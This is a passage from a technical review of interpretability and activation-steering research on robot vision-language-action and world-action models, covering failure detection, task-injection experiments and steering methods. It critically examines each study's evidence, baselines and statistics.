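| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2% | 3% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.91 | 0.89 | 7% | 5% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 7% | 5% |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 | 6% | 3% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 | 4% | 4% |
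| LingBot-VLA, ringing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 | 3% | 2% |
| π0.5, physical arm, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 | 13% | 13% |
| π0.5, physical arm, cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 13% | 0% |

The named features detect failures about as well as the full activations, which is a good result for a detector whose inputs all have readable names. There is little evidence that they do better, because the false-alarm rates of 3% and 6% are only about three and five false alarms in the 88 successful π0.5 episodes of the simulated test.

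The high scores on OpenVLA warrant some caution because its failed episodes run until the time limit, so episode length alone would probably separate most failures from successes. Ahmed and colleagues removed this clue for LingBot-VLA by scoring only the opening frames, and the results there are much weaker, partly because most of the pot failures happen later. However, episode length doesn't fully explain the OpenVLA scores. The named features react 17 to 28 steps after a failure begins, while a simple rule that raises an alarm when an episode outlasts 95% of the successful ones takes 49 to 148 steps.

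On the physical arm, the main detectors' results are consistent with guessing. The researchers recorded only 19 attempts with the pot and 22 with the cups, and the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left few frames to learn from. One variant reached 0.84 on the pot task, catching 8 of 11 failures and raising one false alarm in 8 successes. The researchers had specified this variant in advance but report it because it was the best of several, so the figure is probably optimistic.

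Explaining a failure proved harder than detecting one. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from the record of named features and identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, compared with 16 for a mechanical rule applied to the same record.

The diagnoses also rely on features being inactive. If the "bowl grasped" feature never activates, the diagnosis is that the policy did not represent a grasp. But a feature can be given that name even if it misses up to 95% of real grasps, so its inactivity is weak evidence. On the physical arm, linear probes could read every concept from the activations, including concepts that no SAE feature had been named for. Running such a probe alongside the detector would show whether the policy failed to represent the grasp or the SAE failed to pick it up.

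## What a robot policy stores: an object, an instruction or a path

A feature named "bowl grasped" may respond to the bowl, or only to the spot on the table where the bowl stood in every demonstration. The difference matters when someone moves the bowl. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a policy that puts soup into a basket on command, but leaves the soup on the floor when the basket is five centimetres further left. The policy may represent the basket but get its position wrong, or it may replay a movement to remembered coordinates.

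A researcher cannot distinguish between these explanations by steering a single feature. In the demonstrations, the basket is always in nearly the same place, so a feature for the basket and a feature for the place are active at the same moments. If she strengthens the feature and the arm moves to the basket, both explanations fit the result. She needs to test a situation in which the basket is not in the remembered place.

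### Injecting one task into another

Grant and colleagues try to create this situation by injection. They run a policy on task A and record its activations at every time step. They then start task B and, at each step, overwrite the activations with those from the same step of task A. They reason that a policy with a concept of its task would apply that concept to the scene in front of the camera, whereas a policy that replays coordinates would follow task A's path. In π0.5 they overwrote layers 16 and 17, the last two layers of the action expert, for all 50 tokens that represent the commands in an action chunk.

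The study, first posted in March 2026 and since revised, covers more than 420,000 episodes. It includes five VLAs: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs), X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5. A sixth policy, ACT, takes no instruction and serves as a control.

Let $a_t^{\text{inj}}$ be the command at step $t$ under injection, and $a_t^A$ and $a_t^B$ the commands that the policy gives in ordinary runs of the two tasks. The difference

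$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{A}) - \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{B})$$

is positive when the injected command points more in task A's direction than in task B's. Many tasks begin with the same downward reach, so both cosines can be close to 1. Grant and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.05 as ties and leave them out:

$$\text{override rate} = \Pr\big[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\big|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\big].$$

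An injection that has no effect leaves task B's commands unchanged and scores 0%. One that only disrupts the policy scores about 50%, because a meaningless command is as likely to resemble one task as the other. Grant and colleagues confirmed this on π0.5 with random activations of the same length, which scored 50% in 50 episodes and 45.5% in another 200.

| Policy | Episodes | Override rate | With ties included | Task B completed |
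|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7%, by hand velocity | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| ACT | 10 | 0.0% | not given | 70.0% |

Only π0.5's rate is both high and independent of how one counts. X-VLA's 99.8% excludes 60% of its steps as ties. GR00T's rate drops from 57.0% to 6.7% mainly because the second figure compares the hand's actual velocity instead of the commands. ACT gave exactly the same commands with and without the injection, so the injection never reached its output and the control is uninformative.

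SmolVLA's 52.1%, which is similar to the score of a random push, is the average of two different experiments. Injecting into the action expert gave 78.6%, and the arm reached for the wrong places. Injecting into the vision-language model gave 25.6%, and the arm mostly stalled. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its design, in which the layers of the two networks alternate. But the intervention was also weaker in SmolVLA, because they could replace only what one part of a layer adds to the layer's output, while in the other VLAs they replaced the whole output.

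The choice of tasks also weakens the π0.5 result. About four fifths of its episodes (1,614) come from LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene. Task A's object is therefore still in its usual place during task B, and a robot that looks for the object moves the same way as one that remembers the coordinates.

### Would any policy replay the movement?

Overwriting the last layers of an action expert has a more basic problem. By that depth, even a policy that represents its task perfectly has already processed the scene, located the object and computed the movement. If a researcher replaces that movement with one from another episode, the arm will make the other movement.

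For π0.5 one can show this exactly. Its expert starts from random noise $\varepsilon$ and adds $K$ corrections $v_k$, so the final command in task A is

$$a^A = \varepsilon^A + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k^A .$$

The corrections depend only on the last layer's output. Overwriting that output during task B forces the expert to use task A's corrections, which gives

$$a^{\text{inj}} = \varepsilon^B + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k^A = a^A + (\varepsilon^B - \varepsilon^A).$$

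Neither the image nor the instruction of task B appears on the right-hand side. Grant and colleagues derive the same expression in an appendix and find that the match is exact when they also reuse the noise from task A. We should therefore expect the 99.6% from any policy of this design, whether it stores objects, coordinates or something else. The random activations show that the injected content matters, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the content would also matter if it were a finished motor command.

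In simulation the researchers drew fresh noise, which changed the command a great deal. In two draws, the errors were 2.2 and 3.7 times the length of the command itself. The simulated robot therefore followed task A's path only loosely. Grant and colleagues compared the shapes of whole paths with dynamic time warping, which allows one path to run faster than the other. The hand's path was closer to task A's in 91% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal, but in only 46% of 24 episodes with long tasks. They attribute the lower figure to injected episodes that ended early.

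The override rate can stay high even when the path is out of order. When the researchers shuffled the recorded steps of task A, the rate on the main π0.5 model fell only from 100% to 87%. Commands that point towards the right part of the table on average are apparently enough.

Another test blended the recorded activations with the live ones instead of replacing them. With a 25% share of recorded activations, 4 of 35 episodes followed task A, and with a 50% share, 34 of 35 did. The blending happened at two successive layers, and each layer adds its result to what it receives. Layer 17 therefore took in an already blended input and was blended again, which raised the recorded share at the output to about 44% in the 25% setting and roughly 75% in the 50% setting. Between those values, a simple weighted average of two movements would also go from mostly one to mostly the other, so the jump in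 episodes doesn't necessarily mean that the policy switches suddenly between tasks.

Injecting at an earlier layer would be more informative, because later layers could still use the current image to correct the movement. Grant and colleagues tried five single layers of OpenVLA-OFT, from the first to the last, and all layers at once, but they pooled the results. The rate for the first layer alone, with the image tokens left untouched, would show whether the policy corrects an injected plan that doesn't fit the current image.

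### A physical arm and a moved block

The same team fine-tuned π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial arm, with 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without intervention, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. The team then used two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy into a bowl, and injected activations from one while the instruction asked for the other.

With the stacking task injected, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 attempts. With the toy task injected, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 (69%, 95% interval 50% to 84%). It first reached for the toy in all 26 attempts, and the eight failures began when the gripper lost hold of the soft material. Without injection, the arm never performed the other task in 49 attempts, and with random activations it did so once in 48.

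The researchers then moved the object used in the injected task by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on nothing or on whatever was there. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

These tests reused the noise from the recorded run, so the formula reduces to $a^{\text{inj}} = a^A$. Each injected chunk therefore repeats the recorded commands, which will move the arm to the recorded place. The obvious control is to send the saved commands straight to the motors without running the network. If the arm behaves the same way, we have learned nothing more about the policy from the injection.

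The most informative result came from the test without injection, in which the policy received the ordinary instruction and reached for the moved object. Grant and colleagues conclude that the fixed coordinates belong to the injected program. One can also draw the stronger conclusion that, without injection, this policy uses its cameras to find the object, at least over a distance of 10 to 15 centimetres.

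Behaviour in simulation provides better evidence for remembered positions. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the positions of objects, Grant and colleagues report that π0.5's success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38%. In their own tests, π0.5 failed all 25 episodes in one run of random starting layouts but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring runs. The simulated and physical policies learned from different demonstrations, so one may depend on familiar positions more than the other. A failure also doesn't show where the arm was heading. Measuring whether the hand ends up at the old position, the new one or somewhere between would distinguish replay from poor aim without requiring access to activations.

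Even a policy that replays a movement need not store it in absolute coordinates. In simulation, π0.5's commands are changes in the hand's position, so a replayed sequence ends at the same point on the table only if the hand starts at the same point. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the path might be relative to the scene, and suggest testing this by shifting the whole simulated world. Shifting only the arm's starting position would test whether the path is relative to where the hand starts.

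### What the instruction contributes

Grant and colleagues deleted the instruction to test whether policies replay one path for each scene, in which case the deletion would make no difference. On LIBERO-Goal, where the same scene fits ten tasks, π0.5's success fell from 92.6% to 5.8%. On LIBERO-Object, where the scene makes the task much clearer, π0.5's success fell from 91.0% to 31.6%, while OpenVLA-OFT still reached 96.0% without the instruction. They conclude that policies need language mainly when the scene is ambiguous.

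SmolVLA is an exception, with no successes in 500 attempts on LIBERO-Object without an instruction. Some of the drop in performance may occur because an empty instruction is unlike anything in the training data, and not because information is missing. π0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 attempts when it was told *not* to. A probe on the late layers can distinguish the types of instruction with over 99% accuracy, so the information is present in the network but has little effect on the movement.

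Another experiment in the same paper shows more clearly than the injections what the policy stores, because it leaves the action expert free to respond to the scene. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words, then edited the activations at those words in the vision-language backbone. The edit used a single direction, the average difference between activations under the true instruction and under the filler.

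| Edit to π0.5, with filler words as the instruction | Task completed |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 150 |
| Direction for the task | 113 of 150 |
| Random direction of equal length | 6 of 150 |
| Edit for another task | 2 of 150 |
| True instruction in place of the filler | 139 of 150 |

One direction at layer 2 was thus enough to select a task in most attempts. The rest of the policy used the current image to turn that selection into a movement. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, though they needed a separate vector for each word position. They failed in OpenVLA-OFT.

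The direction may represent the bowl or the bowl's location, because Grant and colleagues computed it in the same scene in which they used it. To distinguish the two, a researcher could compute the direction with the bowl on the left and apply it with the bowl on the right. If the arm goes right, the direction selects the object rather than its location. The injections were meant to test the same distinction, but this experiment would test it at a point in the network where either outcome is possible.

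Some evidence suggests that an object's name matters less than one would expect. When researchers changed only the name and kept the scene fixed, they found no significant change in where π0.5's hand ended up, although one of the three tests had only 60 episodes. The policy may recognise an instruction by its other words, or as a whole sentence.

### Altered words inside the action expert

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, look at individual words more closely. They took 10,000 recorded time steps from LIBERO's long tasks and altered the instruction in five ways:

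- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general term, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as left and right
- naming an object that is not in the scene
- deleting the whole instruction

They then patched the original activations back into the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of GR00T. After each patch they measured the model's training loss, which compares its output with the demonstrated movement.

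In GR00T, reversing a direction had the strongest effect in the early layers, while naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. This pattern is consistent with a policy that relies mostly on the image and uses the instruction for what the image leaves open. Such a policy could pick up a single obvious object without being given its name, but it would need the word "left" or "right" to choose between two plates on a table.

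However, the loss is always measured against the original demonstration, so it would be high whether the policy correctly followed the reversed instruction to the other plate or was merely confused by the change. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore claim only that the words influence the movement. They did not run closed-loop episodes, which would show where the arm goes.

Their map of the layers is reliable for GR00T but not for π0.5. Patching every layer and token separately is slow, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients, and checked selected layers with real patches. For GR00T, the estimated and real effects had a correlation of 0.95, and both show that the action module uses language mainly in its first third. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.09. Reversing directions had the largest positive effect of any alteration in the estimates, but a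 negative effect in the real patches. It is therefore safer to use only the π0.5 results from layers they patched directly.

The study also shows that the size of a change in the activations is a poor guide to its importance. Reversing a direction in GR00T left the overall similarity structure of the activations almost intact but had some of the largest effects on the output.

### Fifty tokens reduced to one

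The action expert has to spread a movement over time, whatever selects it. π0.5 uses 50 tokens, one for each of 50 consecutive commands, and Grant and colleagues found that the differences between these tokens are essential. They trained one set of SAEs on the individual tokens and another on their average, then ran the policy with one layer of the expert replaced by an SAE's reconstruction of it.

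Average success fell from 89.9% to 81.3% with the separate SAEs and to 3.3% with the averaged ones, even though the averaged SAEs explained more than 95% of the variance. They could score that high because an averaged SAE only has to reproduce the average vector. The researchers then wrote that vector into all 50 positions, which removed whatever distinguished the first command from the last. Those differences account for most of the movement when a policy approaches, grasps and lifts within a few chunks.

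| Policy | Original | SAE on each token | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

Grant and colleagues take the table to mean that some architectures keep information about the phase of a movement in separate tokens and others do not. The SmolVLA result is weak support for this, because the intervention again changed only part of each layer. Success also depends on how the copy is written back. In single-layer tests, when the researchers added the SAE's change to the original activations instead of replacing them, success with averaged SAEs rose from 0% to 73% in OpenVLA-OFT and from 3% to 100% in X-VLA. They have no such result for π0.5. The 3% for X-VLA is also far below the 80.4% in the table, which averages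 over 24 layers, so the choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of architecture.

A feature from an averaged SAE may describe the task or the scene quite well, but in π0.5 it cannot explain how the movement develops over time.

### Does predicting the future make a policy more physical?

A VLA learns only to imitate movements, so it less obviously needs a model of how those movements change the scene, but it may form one anyway. In 2025 Molinari, Nevali and colleagues probed OpenVLA for an emergent world model and, according to Grant and colleagues' summary, found such structure. The probes do not show whether OpenVLA uses this structure to produce movements.

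WAMs do learn to predict the scene, so their activations might contain more physics. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, compared four WAMs with three VLAs on LIBERO and trained SAEs on the activations of each model. They sorted the features into three kinds. Memorised features are active in only a few episodes, reactive features follow the current phase of the task, and predictive features indicate later states. The table gives the share of features that are predictive in the activations for the present scene and, where a model has them, for the imagined future. It also shows how far each robot pushed objects it should have left alone.

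| Policy | Type | Success | Movement of wrong objects | Predictive, present | Predictive, future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | joint WAM | 98.0% | 0.017 | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| LingBot-VA | cascaded WAM | 98.0% | 0.174 | 17.0% | 53.2% |
| Fast-WAM | predicts only in training | 95.3% | 0.673 | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| VLA-JEPA | predicts only in training | 97.1% | 0.036 | 13.2% | 16.9% |
| π0 | VLA | 66.9% | 0.814 | 0.8% | none |
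| π0.5 | VLA | 96.6% | 0.687 | 1.2% | none |
| X-VLA | VLA | 95.8% | 0.736 | 0.3% | none |

Three of the WAMs disturbed other objects much less than the VLAs did, with similar success rates. Mai and colleagues could test LingBot-VA only on the long tasks, so the comparison is uneven for that model. Fast-WAM behaved almost like a VLA, although it also learned to predict the future.

Predictive features don't explain this difference well. Cosmos Policy disturbed other objects least, yet it has hardly more predictive features than π0.5, and more than 80% of its features are in the memorised group. Mai and colleagues suggest that a joint model mixes future information into its other activations, where an SAE cannot isolate it. If so, a low share of predictive features is not evidence that a model lacks information about the future.

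The labels are doubtful. Mai and colleagues trained a classifier on 222 features they had labelled by hand. At most 18 of these were predictive, and all of those came from WAMs, so the classifier had no examples of predictive features from a VLA. The fitted classifier treats a feature as predictive mostly if its direction resembles later latent states and it stays active for a long time. The feature's ability to predict the robot's next actions counts slightly against that label.

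A feature that changes slowly can meet both of the main criteria without predicting anything. If a bowl stays in view for the whole episode, a feature for the bowl resembles both present and later states. Reversing time in a check on Fast-WAM hardly lowered the resemblance to "future" states, as expected of slow features. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't show a direction in time or an effect on behaviour.

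An activation can also relate to the future without encoding physical properties. None of these measurements compares how accurately WAMs and VLAs encode an object's velocity, its weight or the force of a contact. The models also differ in size, training data and pretraining, any of which could produce the differences in the table. For a fairer comparison, researchers could train one architecture twice on the same demonstrations, with and without the task of predicting future frames. They could then probe both versions for where an object will be half a second after a given command, and edit that prediction to see whether the arm changes course.

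## Changing a robot's behaviour through its activations

Changing a robot arm's path by editing its network's activations tests an explanation of the network, but it can also be useful in itself. A robot's owner may want it to move more slowly, or to pick up a mug by the handle, without collecting new demonstrations and retraining the policy. Most methods change the activations while the robot runs, using a direction or a set of units identified beforehand. Others retrain the network, and use what researchers have learned about it only to decide which weights to retrain or which data to use.

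### Clamping units that promote a word

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i .$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ for the input $x$, and $w_i$ is that unit's value vector, which is the same for every input. Value vectors lie in the same space as the final output from which the model chooses a token, so a researcher can compute which tokens each vector makes more likely. In PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, one value vector makes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely.

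Häon and colleagues chose their "fast" and "slow" units this way, which requires no robot data. At run time they replaced each chosen unit's $f_i(x)$ with a constant $\alpha$. In simulation they tried sets of 10 and 20 units, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 20. The 28% difference in hand displacement is between steering with "fast" units and steering with "slow" units, so it doesn't show whether the "fast" units make the robot move faster than it would without steering.

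Häon and colleagues also tested steering on a physical UR5 arm. They finetuned π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, on demonstrations that varied in height or speed without the instruction mentioning it. They ran ten episodes for each variant and compared steering against no intervention, adding a descriptive word to the prompt, and steering random units. Steering the "low" units produced the lowest paths and steering the "slow" units produced the slowest movements, and both had more effect than changing the prompt. Steering the "high" and "fast" units gave about the same results as no steering, perhaps because the policy already moved high and fast.

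In the speed test, the computer calculated commands for all variants at every step, but the arm executed only the unsteered ones. This made the comparison fair, because all variants received the same images. It also means that the arm never carried out the slower movements.

Häon and colleagues also clamped "up" units in different layers of OpenVLA. The simulated hand moved by 0.098 on average when they clamped the units in all layers, 0.086 when they clamped only those in late layers, and 0.007 when they clamped only those in early layers. These figures are for the y axis, but the vertical axis in LIBERO is normally z, so they may describe sideways movement.

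### Pushing only as far as necessary

A constant $\alpha$ pushes just as hard when the robot is already behaving as desired. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, adjust the push to the current activations. Offline, they fit a linear probe, which they call an observer, to the average $x$ of a layer's token vectors:

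$$\hat\xi = w \cdot x + b .$$

The quantity $\xi$ can be a property of the next command or of the whole episode, such as which part of a mug the gripper will take. At run time, a controller finds the smallest change $u$ that brings the observer's reading into a chosen range. If the reading is above the upper limit $\xi_{\max}$, the change is

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} .$$

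If the reading is below the lower limit, that limit replaces $\xi_{\max}$. If the reading is within the range, $u$ is zero.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, $x = (3, 2)$, and an observer with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -3$ predicts how high the arm will lift an object, in centimetres. The prediction is $9 + 8 - 3 = 14$, but the limit is 10. Since $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 25$,

$$u = \frac{10 - 14}{25}\,(3, 4) = (-0.48,\ -0.64).$$

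The new activations are $(2.52, 1.36)$, and the observer now reads exactly 10. Adding the same $u$ every time would lower every reading by 4 centimetres, so a predicted lift of 18 would fall only to 14, and one of 8 would fall needlessly to 4. The controller instead adds $2u$ for the lift of 18 and nothing for the lift of 8.

A real layer has many tokens, and the controller adds $u$ to each of them. Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that no smaller change to the tokens shifts their average by $u$. The whole procedure adds about 1% to the computing time.

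They tested it on π0.5 and compared it with Häon's value vectors and with changing the prompt. The wine-bottle results come from 100 simulated starting positions, and the others from 50 attempts per method on a physical arm.

| Desired behaviour | Unsteered | Changed prompt | Value vectors | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
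| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The controller puts the observer's reading into the target range by construction, so the mug result measures how reliable that reading is. In 13 of the 50 steered attempts, the arm still grasped the rim. The observer also had few examples to learn from, since Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted it to the 50 unsteered attempts, only seven of which ended at the handle.

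For the two choices of object, 50 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7%, which would be high when a failure means metal in a blender. On the oven task, the advantage over value vectors is only three more successful attempts.

### Steering the choice of object with learned features

An observer needs labelled episodes, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find candidate features without labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on VLA activations. They report that some features correspond to basic movements or meanings and others to particular memorised episodes, and that steering them changes what the robot does. They also found that finetuning on a small dataset increases memorisation. A policy finetuned on a few dozen demonstrations may therefore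 have fewer general features to steer.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) changes the form of a feature. The position of the robot's hand varies continuously in three dimensions, so an SAE may need many separate features to cover it. A block-sparse featurizer gives each feature a small block of numbers instead of one:

$$\tilde h = \sum_g c_g D_g ,$$

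where $c_g$ contains, for example, three numbers and $D_g$ holds three directions. The featurizer keeps the blocks with the greatest length and sets the rest to zero. The length of a block indicates how strongly the feature is present, and the position within the block gives its value. With blocks of size one, the method becomes an ordinary SAE.

The researchers trained both kinds on 52 million token activations from each model or layer they studied, without averaging the tokens. They then placed two objects at opposite ends of a table, told the VLA MolmoAct2 to pick up one of them, and searched for a few features they could edit to send the arm to the other. They compared each edit with activation patching from a run in which the policy had targeted the other object.

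| Edited tokens | Blocks used | Patching effect recovered | SAE features used | Patching effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name, layer 3 | 2.2 | 83.8% | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| Image patches, layer 7 | 20.4 | 84.6% | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Token from which the action is read, layer 23 | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98.2% |

Counting each block as one feature understates how many numbers are changed. A block contains three numbers, so changing 2.2 blocks means changing up to 6.6 numbers, compared with 3.5 for the SAE. For the image patches, the SAE also transferred better to new scenes.

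Blocks did better than SAE features in full episodes. With blocks, and the object's name edited throughout, the policy chose the other object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 56. With SAE features, it chose the other object in 53 trials and put it in the basket in 45. The user could have requested the other object by changing one word in the instruction, but the results table doesn't include that baseline.

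### Feedback through the layers of a WAM

Researchers can also change activations to preserve a robot's normal behaviour when conditions change. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, studied WAMs under three disturbances: a moved camera, a different starting position for the gripper, and image noise. The abstract describes a contrast between successful and failed episodes, but the method compares activations from clean and disturbed inputs. The resulting direction therefore represents the disturbance, which may not be why the robot fails.

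The simplest correction is to average the differences between clean and disturbed activations and add this average at run time. Hong and colleagues also developed WA-LQR, which adjusts the correction at every layer. They first compress each layer's activations to a short vector $z$ that captures most of the difference. Small changes then pass from layer $l$ to the next almost linearly,

$$\delta z_{l+1} \approx A_l\,\delta z_l + B_l u_l ,$$

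where $\delta z_l$ is the deviation from a target value along the clean-versus-disturbed direction and $u_l$ is the push. The pushes minimise

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\big(\delta z_l^\top Q_l\,\delta z_l + u_l^\top R_l u_l\big) + \delta z_L^\top Q_L\,\delta z_L ,$$

where $Q$ penalises deviations and $R$ penalises large pushes. This is a standard problem in control theory, the linear quadratic regulator, and its solution has the form $u_l = -K_l\,\delta z_l$. The matrices $K_l$ can be computed offline. With one layer, one dimension, $A = B = 1$ and equal penalties for the push and the final deviation, the best push removes half of the deviation.

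The method needs a direction that separates clean from disturbed activations. With few samples and thousands of dimensions, a plane can almost always separate two groups, so Hong and colleagues tested for separation using only the three main axes of variation. Clean and disturbed activations were separable for some groups of tasks in Cosmos Policy and DiT4DiT, but hardly in LingBot-VA. They then measured success on simulated LIBERO tasks, with 90 to 150 episodes in each cell of the table below. Their prompt baseline, tried on Cosmos Policy, split the instruction into smaller steps.

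| Model and disturbance | Unsteered | Prompt | Fixed addition | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy, camera | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos Policy, gripper | 61.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos Policy, noise | 26.7% | 0.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper | 65.7% | not given | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, noise | 15.6% | not given | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera | 48.0% | not given | 41.0% | 51.0% |
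| LingBot-VA, gripper | 72.0% | not given | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, noise | 59.0% | not given | 38.0% | 56.0% |

The paper's largest claimed improvement is 41 percentage points. In these averages, the fixed addition produced that gain on noisy images in Cosmos Policy, while WA-LQR's largest gain was 33 points. Feedback seems more useful for avoiding damage. In LingBot-VA, the fixed addition lowered success on noisy images by 21 points, while WA-LQR changed it by three points, which is within the sampling error.

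It is too early to attribute the difference between models to architecture. Without intervention, LingBot-VA performed much better under noise than the others, so there may have been less disturbance to find and correct. This doesn't explain the camera results, where LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy started at about the same level but only Cosmos Policy clearly improved. However, the three models also differ in their training, and Hong and colleagues tested LingBot-VA on groups of tasks they had selected for Cosmos Policy.

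### Retraining selected parts

Robotic Steering, the method in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (Mitra, Luo and colleagues, 2025), uses 20 demonstrations of a task to choose which attention heads to finetune. It does not edit the activations at run time.

For each head, they take its output at one time step and find the most similar outputs in the other demonstrations. They average the movements recorded at those moments and compare the result with the movement the demonstrator made. A small error means the head groups together situations that require similar movements. They choose the 20 heads with the smallest errors from the 144 in the language model. They then finetune these heads' query weights, which help determine what each head attends to, and the feed-forward layers beside them. The updates use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which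 learns a correction $BA$ to a weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices.

On a physical Franka arm, Mitra and colleagues compared this with LoRA applied to all heads, using 40 attempts per task.

| Task | π0, all heads | π0, selected | π0.5, all heads | π0.5, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a mug | 75% | 80% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Press a button hard | 45% | 75% | 90% | 85% |
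| Pick up a cube | 75% | 90% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Put a cube in a bowl | 60% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| Push a cup to a bowl | 10% | 17.5% | 20% | 27.5% |

Training only the selected heads beat LoRA in nine of the ten comparisons, not all ten, so the paper's claim that it matches or beats LoRA everywhere is wrong. It also took about a fifth less time for π0. But the LoRA baseline had nearly 1.8 billion trainable parameters, compared with 79 million for Robotic Steering, and a model with that many may overfit 20 demonstrations. Training twenty randomly chosen heads would show whether the gain comes from the choice of heads or just from training fewer parameters.

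The paper's ablations also cast doubt on the explanation. Finetuning only the queries of the selected heads gave 10% success on the marker task, while finetuning the feed-forward layers as well gave 80%. All heads in a layer share its feed-forward network, so the method may be selecting layers rather than heads. Choosing heads by how much performance fell when noise was added to them gave only 15%, so the heads the original policy depends on most are apparently not the best ones to retrain.

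Internal features can also guide the choice of training data. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* identifies a feature in π0.5 that is active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers used this feature to find similar moments in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. They then finetuned the policy without training it on the actions at those moments, which made up 1.4% of the training tokens.

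To test recovery, they closed the physical robot's gripper before it had grasped anything. The retrained policy took 12.9 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with 3.1 for the ordinary policy and 4.3 after random masking. The paper's text gives different averages, 14.25 and 1.89 seconds, which also show a large delay. The retrained policy still completed all 20 ordinary trials. The experiment deliberately removed a useful skill. Adding more recovery examples would test whether the same feature can also help improve a skill.

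### What a successful push proves

Ahmed and colleagues describe steering as the test of whether a model uses a feature. Steering is a good test of whether the feature *can* affect behaviour, especially when random units have no such effect, as in Häon's trials on the UR5. But it doesn't show whether the policy normally relies on the feature. Clamping a unit at 20 when it rarely exceeds 2 may affect the arm through a pathway that the policy doesn't use in ordinary episodes. Removing the feature's normal activity and checking whether the behaviour disappears would test whether the policy relies on it.

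A successful push doesn't confirm the feature's name either. For example, it can't distinguish a feature for a basket from one for the basket's usual place. The mug observer may have learned to detect which side the arm approaches from, and turning the mug around would test this. In the trials with block features, the researchers randomised the positions of the objects and the basket, which makes this kind of explanation less likely.

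The depth of the edit also matters. Editing the single block at layer 23 of MolmoAct2 changes the arm's target almost perfectly, but the policy may already have computed where to go by that layer, as in Grant and colleagues' injections into the last layers of π0.5. Steering successfully along one direction also doesn't show that the policy stores the whole variable in that direction. Choosing between a handle and a rim requires only a push one way or the other, whereas Joseph and colleagues used dozens of probe directions to set a ball's motion to any angle.

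### Compared with a prompt, a filter or finetuning

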